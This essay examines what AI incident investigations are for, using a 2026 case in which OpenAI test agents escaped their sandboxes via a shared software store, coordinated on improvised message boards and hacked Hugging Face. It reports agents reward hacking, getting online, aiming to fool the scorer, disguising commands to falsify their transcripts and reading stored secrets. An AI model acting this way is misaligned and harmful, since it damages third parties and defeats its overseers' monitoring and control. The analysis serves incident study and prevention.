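# What investigations of AI failures are for

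## Four questions an investigation can answer

An incident investigation is an inquiry into what went wrong and why. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have long held them routinely, but the practice is only now taking shape for artificial intelligence. People who call for an investigation of an AI failure often want different things from it. Some want to know whether anyone could have predicted the failure. Others want to know whether the company noticed the warnings and acted on them, who is responsible, or what everyone else should learn.

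An incident in July 2026 raised all four questions. The AI company OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into software. The models worked as agents, each carrying out a long task in many steps using a computer and other tools. Each agent had its own computer environment, cut off from the internet and from the other agents. Some agents passed messages through an unapproved channel, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed them to do this. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents took credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories.

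The first improvised message dates from May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. After an outage in early July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The intrusion ran from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face announced it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems only on July 19, connected it with the break-in a day later, and told the public on July 21. OpenAI published a report on August 26. The same day, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and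 about 700 in the attack. In five days the agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

### Training, testing and reading an agent

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a grader (often another program) scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. Over a very large number of tasks, the model gets good at them. The method is attractive because nobody has to write down how to do the task, but this also means that training strengthens any behavior that scores well, even if developers didn't want it.

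Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend. In the stock example, from about ten years ago, an agent playing a boat-racing video game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the blog post published with the technical report, recalls that case and adds a newer one. An agent in training had to recreate a program without access to the original. It found a flaw in the testing interface, used it to reach the original, copied the code into its answer and received a high reward. Training then made that kind of behavior more likely. Reward hacking is hard to eliminate, partly because developers often want agents to find clever shortcuts, and it can be difficult to tell shortcuts from cheating across millions of attempts at a time.

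OpenAI measures what a model can do before deciding what safeguards it needs, and it also tests research models that it never intends to release. The July test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can turn a given weakness in a program into a working break-in. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text called the flag. OpenAI runs the test without the filters that stop its public models from doing such work, because a low score with the filters on could result from either a weak model or a good filter.

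This is why agents work in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that should keep their actions from reaching other systems. A sandbox usually has some openings. Agents need ordinary software packages to do their tasks, and OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal store, which was connected to the internet to download packages. The store became the unapproved channel because agents in separate sandboxes all used it, so one agent could leave something there for another to find.

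Investigators of such an event have evidence that is rare elsewhere, and its closest equivalent in aviation may be the cockpit voice recorder. A model writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, in more or less ordinary language before and between its actions, and the developer can store the text and read it later. For instance, the reasoning of the agent that left the first note in May survives: "Could communicate by uploading note ‘anyone found softtrace?’ but likely no."

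Investigators also have to decide how far to trust this text. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought openly included a plan to cheat on a coding test by skipping the checks. The paper also cites the finding that if developers penalise a model for reasoning about reward hacking, it can learn to hide the misbehaviour rather than stop it. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, according to Wijk and colleagues. The volume of text is a further difficulty. The outside researchers had around 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents.

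### Incidents, classes and causes

An *incident* here is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted outside its permitted bounds in a way that could have. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses a narrower definition. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for potential harm. The harms it counts are injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The notes that agents left for each other in May would be a hazard at most under the OECD's definition. The wider definition used here puts them in the same category as the break-in, which makes the two easier to examine together.

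A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In July 2026, while some agents were busy with Hugging Face, others planted a doctored file under a trusted name in OpenAI's software store, where another program might have run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any program did. This near miss was also an incident, because the agents had gone outside their bounds, so the two terms overlap.

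A *failure class* is a group of failures that share a mechanism, so that a remedy for one should help against the others. Deciding which class an event belongs to can take months. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first understood the July event primarily as a security issue. By September it saw the intrusion as one result of a broader problem, in which models resorted to strategies their developers did not want when a task was hard. This changed which other failures counted as related, although the facts of the break-in were the same. If the event is classed as a security issue, the related cases are other intrusions, and the obvious remedies are patches and stronger barriers. The broader class also includes the copied software from the training run, where stronger barriers would help only a little.

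A failure is *novel* when its class is new to a named party, such as a company, the industry or science. Hugging Face called the intrusion "different from anything we had handled before", which describes only that company's experience. The intrusion may not have been new to the industry or to science.

A *contributing factor* is a condition without which the incident would have been less likely or less severe. Ezell and colleagues sort these factors, of which there are usually several, into three kinds: features of the system, such as its training; features of the context, such as the tools available to the agent; and errors in the agent's own processing, which the first two help to cause. In their example, an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger because it took hidden text on a web page for an instruction. The hostile page is a factor, and so is the developer's failure to screen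 what the agent reads. Different people are in a position to block the page and to add the screening.

A *root cause* is a contributing factor that someone has judged deep enough that removing it would prevent the whole class of failures. That judgement is partly a choice. For the July incident, a security engineer might stop at the flaws in the software store, while someone who trains models might trace the incident further back, to the rewards that had encouraged agents to look for flaws. Neither would be wrong. Sometimes no single factor is the root cause. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it flatter users more than the company had intended. OpenAI's explanation, which Ezell and colleagues quote, was that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem only in combination.

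### The questions side by side

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and sets out seven dimensions in which such systems differ. The policy goal comes first, ahead of who reports to whom, how far a risk must have turned into harm before it counts, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. Putting the goal first makes sense for investigations too, because an investigator who doesn't know what an inquiry is for can't tell when the evidence is sufficient.

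| Question | Evidence it needs | What it is compared against | How sure the answer must be | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was it predictable? | What people had published, measured or written down before the event | The expectations of a competent person with that material | A rough probability will do | A forecast judgement |
| Were warnings noticed and acted on? | Alerts, messages and decisions inside the organisation, with their times | The organisation's own rules and the practice of similar ones | Firm on the facts, open to argument on the standard | An audit finding |
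| Who is responsible? | Who did what, what they knew, what they owed to whom, what harm followed | A duty in law, contract or professional rules | As sure as the law demands: more likely than not in most civil cases, beyond reasonable doubt for a crime | Liability or a sanction |
| What should others learn? | The mechanism, and the conditions that set it off | Other events, and the same event with a condition changed | Sure enough to justify the cost of the remedy | A recommendation |

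Predictability is the only one of the four questions for which investigators have to ignore most of what they know. They can't use anything learned after July 13, because the question is what somebody could have expected in June. Fortune (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson who called the event "an unprecedented incident". That may well be right, but an unprecedented event can still be unsurprising. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues roughly this, saying that AI systems had cheated on tests for years and had recently become as good at hacking as the best people, and that the break-in was the natural result of combining the two. IST, a policy institute, almost certainly agrees that the event was predictable, judging by the title of its analysis, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026).

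Some of this disagreement is about what "it" refers to. It was close to certain that some agent would cheat on some test in 2026, but much less likely that hundreds of agents would organise themselves and break into one particular company. The investigator has to say which of these a forecast judgement is about. The judgement should include a probability, or at least a word such as "likely" that the investigator is willing to translate into one.

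The question about warnings is about people and organisations, and answering it requires a standard of conduct. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post of the same day, it writes "should have". Only the second wording implies a standard, and an auditor would want to know whether that standard is OpenAI's own response plan, what a comparable company would have done with the same alerts, or something stricter because of what the models could do.

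Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. An audit finding would also require knowing who saw each sign, what they took it to mean and why they decided as they did. Logs of the agents' behaviour don't record this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contained essentially no reasoning from the company's employees. That omission matters little for explaining how the agents got out, but the missing reasoning is most of the evidence needed to answer the question about warnings.

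Assigning responsibility takes much of the same material and more, because a sanction has to apply to a particular person or company, and it matters what they knew. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told the news outlet Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that hacking a website is an offence only if done knowingly. He also thought the law on hacking by AI was still unclear. OpenAI evidently did not set out to attack Hugging Face, but if an agent writes that it knows it is out of bounds, a case might depend on whether that counts as anybody's knowledge. Civil claims can rest on carelessness instead, and they have a lower standard of proof. Hugging Face reported the incident to law enforcement, and several state attorneys general expressed interest, according to two experts quoted by Common Dreams. The same experts said that no government agency had both the mandate and the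 expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct.

The last question is whether the same failure could happen elsewhere. OpenAI wrote that the lessons "extend to the entire AI industry", which implies that the same mechanism could cause failures at other companies that train agents by reward and put them in sandboxes with openings. To support that claim, an investigator needs to know how the failure worked in enough detail to say what would have stopped it. Ezell and colleagues say it helps to have logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. An investigator may also use replay, running the model again in a reconstruction of the event, usually with one condition changed.

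For this purpose, it hardly matters who was on duty that week. The proof also doesn't have to be very strong if the remedy is easy. A company that hears of agents leaving each other messages in a shared software store can check its own store without waiting to learn exactly how much the messages contributed at OpenAI. A recommendation to stop training a whole type of model would need much stronger evidence.

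In practice, people ask these questions together. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI's executives in July and asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported. He also asked for the details of the hack so that the industry could study them. He was thus seeking lessons as well as what was at least partly redress. Wijk and colleagues mainly investigated what the agents did and why, and had agreed with OpenAI to leave aside the company's safeguards and its handling of the investigation. Their report is therefore much more useful for drawing lessons about agents than for judging the company.

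### When the answers come apart

In an invented case, a supermarket chain runs an agent that orders stock, and one of its dairy suppliers runs another agent that plans deliveries. Both agents keep notes in a spreadsheet the two firms share. One night the chain's agent mistakes the dairy agent's notes for instructions from its own staff and orders forty lorry-loads of yoghurt.

If nobody had seen two agents get confused in this way before, and a panel of experts shown the whole set-up a week earlier would not have thought of it, then the failure was unpredictable. The chain was still careless. Its staff had switched off the alert for very large orders because it went off too often, and the night manager watched lorry bookings fill the screen for three hours and then went home. A court might make the chain pay for all of the yoghurt because of that carelessness, or might split the bill between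 the chain and the dairy, depending on the contract. The lesson is general and has little to do with the alert. Any company whose agent reads a file that somebody else's agent can write to is open to the same confusion, even if its night managers are excellent.

If the alert had been on, the manager would have cancelled the order within a minute and no lorry would have left the dairy. The event would have been a near miss, with nothing to pay for and no carelessness to find. It would still have been just as unpredictable, and every other company with a shared spreadsheet would have had just as much to learn from it.

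## Could the failure have been foreseen?

Predictability makes more sense as a relation between a description of an event, a body of knowledge and a date than as a property of the event itself. It can be written as P(D | K, t), the probability that a competent person who knew K on date t would have given to an event of description D happening within a stated period. For example, an insider in July could have thought a break-in likely even if an outsider in April would have found the same break-in almost unthinkable.

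Whether a failure looks foreseeable depends on how it is described. A detailed description can never be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. In June, nobody would have given a noticeable probability to "about 700 OpenAI agents will attack Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13", but even ordinary events can't be forecast in that much detail. "Something will go wrong with AI this year" was certain but too vague to be useful. A critic can therefore describe almost any failure loosely enough to make it look predictable, while a company can add enough detail to make it look like bad luck. The descriptions worth arguing about are specific enough that someone who believed the forecast would have changed something.

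### Three descriptions of the July incident

The loosest useful description of the failure is that an agent cheated on a test, and by the summer of 2026 that was a very safe prediction. OpenAI calls reward hacking a "long-standing problem" and finds it in all current frontier language models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue begun for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR took 18 of them from its own tests of what models can do, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, mainly Anthropic's reports on its own models, and companies shared the last two anonymously.

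METR scored each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception. Twenty-five cases involved some of both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. The catalogue has no denominator, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents behave like this. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the May assessment, concludes that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them, or to appear to. ExploitGym, the July test, had many hard tasks, and OpenAI found that 198 of its 898 had never been solved by any model.

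A more specific description of the failure is that agents would reach the internet through a shared service. OpenAI had built its sandboxes partly to stop unauthorised network activity, so it had probably considered that agents might try to get online. In its May assessment, METR treated breaking out of sandboxes and using exploits to get online as standard examples of overreach. Only an insider could have known that OpenAI's agents all used one software store with a connection to the internet. An insider could also have learned that the store's software, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, isn't designed to keep its users from seeing each other's activity. Agents in training had already got online through the store by May 26, and a team at OpenAI noticed at around that time, so from then on OpenAI had reason to expect it to happen again.

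The third description is that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents would cooperate to attack an outside company. OpenAI calls the July incident "the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote afterwards that the typical publicly documented case from six months earlier was a single agent editing the tests it had to pass or opening a file of answers.

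The closest dated prediction is probably METR's judgement in May that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR expected more robust ones to become substantially more plausible within months. This forecast got the general direction right but did not quite match what happened in July, when OpenAI itself had launched the agents and they were pursuing test scores. METR had also found agents noticeably weaker at stealth and strategic judgement than at engineering. Someone who read this in June and put the chance of mass cooperation at a few per cent for the rest of the year would not have been careless. People inside OpenAI should have given a higher estimate, because they knew the company had trained its internal research model for persistence and for working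 with other agents.

### New to whom?

The right response to a novel failure depends on whom it surprised. If it was new only to the operator, others already knew about it and the operator hadn't heard, so incidents need to be shared better. If it surprised the whole industry but researchers had already described it, practitioners need to read the research. A failure that is new to science is harder to address, because reading would not have helped and somebody has to run experiments.

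Cheating was already well known, and the hacking wasn't very new either. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, said that the agents invented no wholly new method, but stood out for combining several weaknesses and continuing into a live system. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told the magazine that people had run tests like OpenAI's for years. Saxe thought the models had since become powerful enough for a failed test to spill into real systems.

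Cooperation on this scale seems to have been new to the industry, but it is less clear whether it was new to science. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official messaging tool, and believes that the habit spread from there to improvised channels. Researchers have long known that trained behaviour can spread to situations where nobody wanted it, but they can't predict from this which behaviour will spread where. After the incident, OpenAI searched its old training records and found rare cases of agents using improvised channels with the official tool switched off. Unauthorised data sharing by agents had also risen sharply over one training run. So OpenAI had this evidence before July, but as far as anyone has said, nobody had read it.

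### Normal accidents and epistemic accidents

Sociologists have two well-known explanations of why some accidents can't be foreseen. Charles Perrow gave one in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways the designers never planned, and so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Such systems will occasionally have a serious accident when several small, ordinary faults combine, and there are too many possible combinations for anyone to check them all beforehand.

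John Downer, in *737-Cabriolet* (2011), described a different kind, the epistemic accident, which happens because engineers held a reasonable belief that turned out to be false. The title refers to a Boeing 737 of Aloha Airlines that lost a large piece of its cabin roof in flight in 1988. Engineers had expected the structure to keep any tear in the skin small, and they had tests to support this. In an old airframe, however, many tiny cracks joined up and the tear kept going. (The official investigation put more weight on the airline's failure to find the cracks, so even the textbook case has a rival reading.)

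The distinction affects how much investigators can learn. A normal accident will probably never recur in the same form, so its details teach little about the next one. Perrow's remedy is to make the system simpler or more loosely coupled. An epistemic accident can recur wherever people hold the same false belief, and investigating it produces new knowledge. Downer expected epistemic accidents mostly in new technology, where beliefs have been tested least.

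The July incident, as OpenAI describes it, resembles the accidents Perrow wrote about, in which separate faults combine. It involved unexpected coordination, unknown flaws in supporting software, and indirect network paths. At Three Mile Island the faults combined by chance, but agents that keep working on an impossible task will try one combination after another, and will sometimes find one that chance would hardly ever have produced.

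Downer's idea fits parts of the incident, provided that the false beliefs were reasonable. The belief that separate sandboxes kept the agents apart is a fairly weak candidate, because someone could have checked it against how the store worked. It was also unwise to rely on the store having no unknown flaws while testing agents on their ability to exploit software. The best candidate is the belief that agents with separate tasks and no official means of working together would work separately, having no reason to help each other. That belief was sensible in April, but by the end of May OpenAI had evidence against it.

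### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

Everyone who now judges how predictable July was knows how it ended, and psychologists have measured how such knowledge distorts judgement. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, first published in 1975), students in Israel read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, each with four possible outcomes. One account described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the account. Others also read a final sentence giving the "true" outcome, which differed between groups and was therefore usually false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

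Students who were told no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the average probability of a Gurkha victory from 21.3% to 38.4%. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four different events, which gave 24 such comparisons. In every one, students rated the reported outcome as more likely than students who were told no outcome did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for unlikely outcomes, relative to their starting probability.

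Fischhoff then told 80 new students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The gap shrank only slightly, to 9.2 points. Another group of 94 had to guess the answers of other students who hadn't known the outcome. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. This last experiment is closest to the position of an investigator, who has to work out what somebody else could have expected.

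Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British won rated this fact's relevance 5.78 out of 7, while those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11. The same thing happens with logs. An investigator who reads the agent's May 12 note today will find it hard not to see the beginnings of a message board, although in May it was just a file containing a request for another file.

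The finding has held up reasonably well, though some replications have failed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a fairly large effect (0.60 standard deviations), and two failures. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a moderate average effect of 0.39. An effect of that size can matter when a verdict is close, but it isn't large enough to make a very surprising failure look like an obvious danger.

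For *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. For $100,000 a year, the city could pay an operator to watch the bridge in winter and prevent a flood that would cost $1 million, so the students had to favour the operator if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. One group heard the case as a planning meeting before any flood, and 24% of them chose to hire the operator. A second group heard nearly the same evidence as a trial after a flood, and 57.7% of them held the city liable for not hiring one. A third group also heard the trial, but the judge warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways things could have turned out. The warning made almost no difference, and 56.0% of them held the city liable.

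The study's groups were small, the students did not deliberate as a jury would, and a trial may put people in a more blaming mood than a planning meeting. Kamin and Rachlinski also suggest that the judgments made in foresight could be the biased ones, since people may underrate whatever has not happened yet. People who cite the study often leave this possibility out. The gap between the groups shows that at least one of them was wrong, but not which. Underrating what has not happened yet is a current concern for AI. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that, before July, people often dismissed warnings of such incidents as hypothetical or alarmist.

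Most attempts to remove the bias have failed. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warning people has no discernible effect, though helping them to reconstruct past perspectives might help. Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier studies in which urging people to try harder, or paying them for unbiased answers, didn't work either. Professional training doesn't seem to remove the bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes research in which judges who knew of a harm believed much more strongly that they would have foreseen it than judges who didn't know of it.

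Making people consider other explanations for the outcome reduces hindsight bias somewhat, Roese and Vohs (2012) conclude in their review. Writing the alternatives or reasons down seems to matter, and the Duluth jurors did not have to do this. *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment* adds that the bias varies with how easily alternatives come to mind, so asking for a long list could backfire when the person struggles to fill it. Instructions might still help, since Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, reported promising results from one given to jurors. But the only method Kamin and Rachlinski thought might remove the bias completely was to keep the outcome from the people judging.

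### Was July a rare confluence?

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The three it names are impossible tasks in the test, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. If each independently had a one-in-ten chance of occurring, all three would coincide in one test out of a thousand. But two of them were part of the set-up. The impossible tasks were in ExploitGym every time anyone ran it, and OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent. Only the messages were uncertain, so on these invented numbers the chance rises from one in a thousand to one in ten.

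The number of agents matters as well. If any one agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would do so is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. This assumes that the agents act independently, but many are copies of the same model, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, behaviour that is rare for a single agent may be almost routine in a test that launches tens of thousands, and once one agent had started a message board, the others could find it. The three ingredients also reinforced each other. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the unsolved set, and that agents became more likely to join the longer they worked.

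The word "outlier" is easier to defend if it compares the July test with ordinary use. In OpenAI's later experiments, the instructions and software that surround its public products made the models less likely to break into infrastructure, with the largest reduction more than 100-fold. This is useful for customers to know, but it has less bearing on how predictable the July test was, because OpenAI had chosen to run that test without those protections.

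The best evidence that July was surprising comes from Cotra, who listed five things she had got wrong when she began investigating:

- She had expected a few separate escapes, or perhaps a test that used several agents on purpose, and instead found about 1,200 agents that had organised themselves.
- She had suspected that reports of agents "leaving notes" were a garbled account of something harmless. There were several working message boards.
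- She had assumed that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks. In fact they had already found a general way to produce the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.
- She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to gain information for the group.
- She had not expected serious efforts to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands disguised as other commands.

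Cotra made these guesses in late July, after OpenAI had announced that its models had escaped and hacked Hugging Face, so they are not evidence about whether anyone could have foreseen an escape. They do show that an expert who knew what OpenAI had announced was still wrong about the scale, the methods and the motive. Her surprise about the transcripts fits the earlier record, because none of METR's 44 cases involved an agent effectively erasing evidence from its logs. The self-sacrifice may be the most novel item, since it is hard to see as a larger version of ordinary cheating.

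If anything, she may have understated her surprise. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. The same effect makes it unwise to rely on anyone who now remembers foreseeing what happened in July.

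People who say the failure was predictable have evidence beyond memory. Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK government's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that safety researchers had warned for years about models choosing actions nobody intended. But many of those warnings had no date and no definite description, so it's hard to say what would have counted against them. Some of the loudest came from AI companies, and many listeners took them for marketing. Whether the failure could have been foreseen still depends on how it is described. OpenAI could and should have expected another escape through the shared store by July. On the public record, an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents was a remote possibility, though a few people had roughly the right picture of it.

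### A blind review of the record

That verdict comes from hindsight too, and a fairer one would have to come from people who don't know what happened. An investigator could start by limiting the record to what existed on a chosen date. For July, the two natural dates are May 1, before the first notes, and July 6, the day before OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. The investigator should keep public material and OpenAI's internal material in separate files, so that a panel can judge what the industry could have expected separately from what OpenAI could. METR keeps updating its catalogue, so the record would need a copy from the chosen date. It should also include false alarms and failed predictions, because a forecaster at the time would have had to sort through those as well.

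The panel would then estimate the chance of several events, described at different levels of detail, before learning which had occurred. If the only file they see is from a test that went wrong, they will guess that it went wrong. Mixing in files from tests in which nothing went wrong would help, and would also show whether the panel can tell the two kinds apart. Panellists should write down their reasons and any precautions they would have taken. The investigator would then compare their estimates with dated predictions published before the event. If both were low, that would be strong evidence that the event was a real surprise. If the panel's estimates were high and the published predictions were low, either the experts of the time were complacent or the panel could infer the outcome from the file.

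It is now hard to find a security expert who hasn't heard of the Hugging Face incident. Investigators could disguise the companies and the details, or put the questions to an AI model whose training data ended before July, though they would have to check that the data included nothing later. It would be easier to collect forecasts routinely before risky tests, when nobody knows the outcome. This takes perhaps an hour of a few people's time, and the answers might lead to changes in the test.

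### What a verdict of "unpredictable" excuses

Suppose the panel gave the mass attack a 2% chance. That would excuse OpenAI for having no plan specifically for hundreds of cooperating agents, and it would be unfair to call an engineer incompetent for not imagining them. But it would not show that OpenAI had taken enough care, because that also depends on how much harm the attack could do. In the Duluth case, the threshold was 10% only because a flood would cost ten times as much as the operator. If a precaution costs a thousandth of the harm it prevents, a 0.1% chance of that harm is enough to justify it.

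Some precautions also work without a correct forecast. Saxe told Scientific American that OpenAI probably should have found a way to cut its test environment off from the rest of the world, while admitting to not knowing the details of the set-up. That precaution would not have required predicting anything about message boards. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who drew a similar lesson from the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, that since nothing will provide certainty, "our plans must work without it".

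The excuse that a failure was unforeseeable also weakens as warning signs appear. An attack that was close to unforeseeable on May 1 was much less so on July 6, after agents had exchanged notes, reached the internet and overloaded the software store until it failed. Other companies that test agents in similar environments have been able to read about all of this since August, so they would have a hard time calling a similar failure of their own unpredictable.

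## Were the warning signs noticed and acted on?

Vigilance is how well an organisation noticed, understood and acted on the warnings it received. A warning has to get through five steps before it does any good:

1. A signal exists, because some log, sensor or person has recorded that something is off. If there is no signal, the remedy is to record more.
2. Someone sees it. A log that nobody reads warns nobody, so the organisation needs an alert, or somebody whose job is to look.
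3. Someone grasps what it means. When this step fails, the people looking need different knowledge, or need to talk to another team.
4. It reaches a person with the authority to act. This takes rules about what staff must pass up, and to whom.
5. That person acts. If people with authority tend to wait, the organisation can make pausing the default.

If each of the five steps works nine times out of ten, a warning gets through all of them only 59% of the time (0.9^5). An organisation can therefore be fairly good at every step and still miss about four warnings in ten. A better monitor improves only the first two steps.

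### OpenAI's record from May to July 2026

The earliest signs were faint, and it would be harsh to blame anyone for missing them. According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a file to the software store on April 20. On May 8, an agent with an impossible task tried and failed to get online through the store. Some later activity looks more alarming now because it involved Hugging Face. On May 13, an agent looking for a missing file used a Hugging Face access token that somebody had left exposed on the internet. On May 26, agents used six such tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for web requests. OpenAI has found no link between this activity and the July break-in, and it isn't clear whether anyone noticed the activity at the time.

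Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. So this warning got through the first two steps within about two weeks of the first note. What happened next is unknown. The team may have failed to grasp the warning's meaning and treated it as a curiosity, or they may have been worried and told people who couldn't act on it. Outsiders can't tell which remedy was needed without the employees' reasoning, which Mowshowitz complained was missing.

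The delay may also have affected how a new model was trained, though this was hard to see at the time. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference to date the start of training for a "highly persistent" new model to June 11. This was apparently the research model that led the July intrusion, and it trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. Action by OpenAI in the first week of June might have changed what the model learned as well as what it could reach.

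On June 27, a security tool flagged scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as an improvised message board and a way into the network. The responders were essentially right, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The evening before the alert, agents had gained administrator access to the store and created accounts. Responders found an unauthorised account on July 5, and might have found one eight days earlier if they had kept looking.

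OpenAI hasn't published the reasons for the advice. One possible reason is that agents in ExploitGym are supposed to break into software, so signs of hacking could look like the test working normally. In that case, the staff needed a better idea of what abnormal hacking looks like. If they understood the danger but thought they lacked the authority to stop a test, they needed clearer permission.

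Late on July 4, the store collapsed under the agents' activity, and an alert the next day led to a much larger response. Staff found the unauthorised account, took the store offline, saved its contents, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the hole that had given them control. On July 6 they reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the store's software. By the standards of an ordinary break-in, the response was quick and competent. But those in charge did not know about the message board or understand why the messages mattered, although one team had seen the board in May and responders had found it again on June 27.

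Responders to a break-in normally worry that the intruder will return. Here the intruders were agents from OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents had reached the internet again.

OpenAI's technical report mentions no alert at the company during the intrusion. OpenAI had monitors that read chains of thought and flag bad behaviour, but it had not switched them on for these tests, so nobody saw the signals. OpenAI did see a later warning, Hugging Face's announcement on July 16. It contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts.

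OpenAI finally discovered its agents' connection to the Hugging Face intrusion through an alert about a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. A security tool flagged odd use of credentials at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's software store, so they might have worked out the connection themselves before long.

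OpenAI's planned changes mainly address the fourth and fifth steps, which suggests it thinks the process broke there. It is writing rules for which behaviours staff must escalate, specifying which teams must respond, and deciding who can stop a run or approve its restart. OpenAI also notes that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which may help explain why security staff could find the message board without seeing why it mattered.

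### "Could have" or "should have"

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its blog post that they "should have". It also admitted in the blog post that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident.

Journalists mostly quoted the milder verb, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Fortune do. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes "should" but attributes it to the technical report. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, makes a stronger claim than OpenAI did with either verb. An earlier response might not have prevented the breach, since OpenAI did respond on July 5 and the agents were out again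 three days later.

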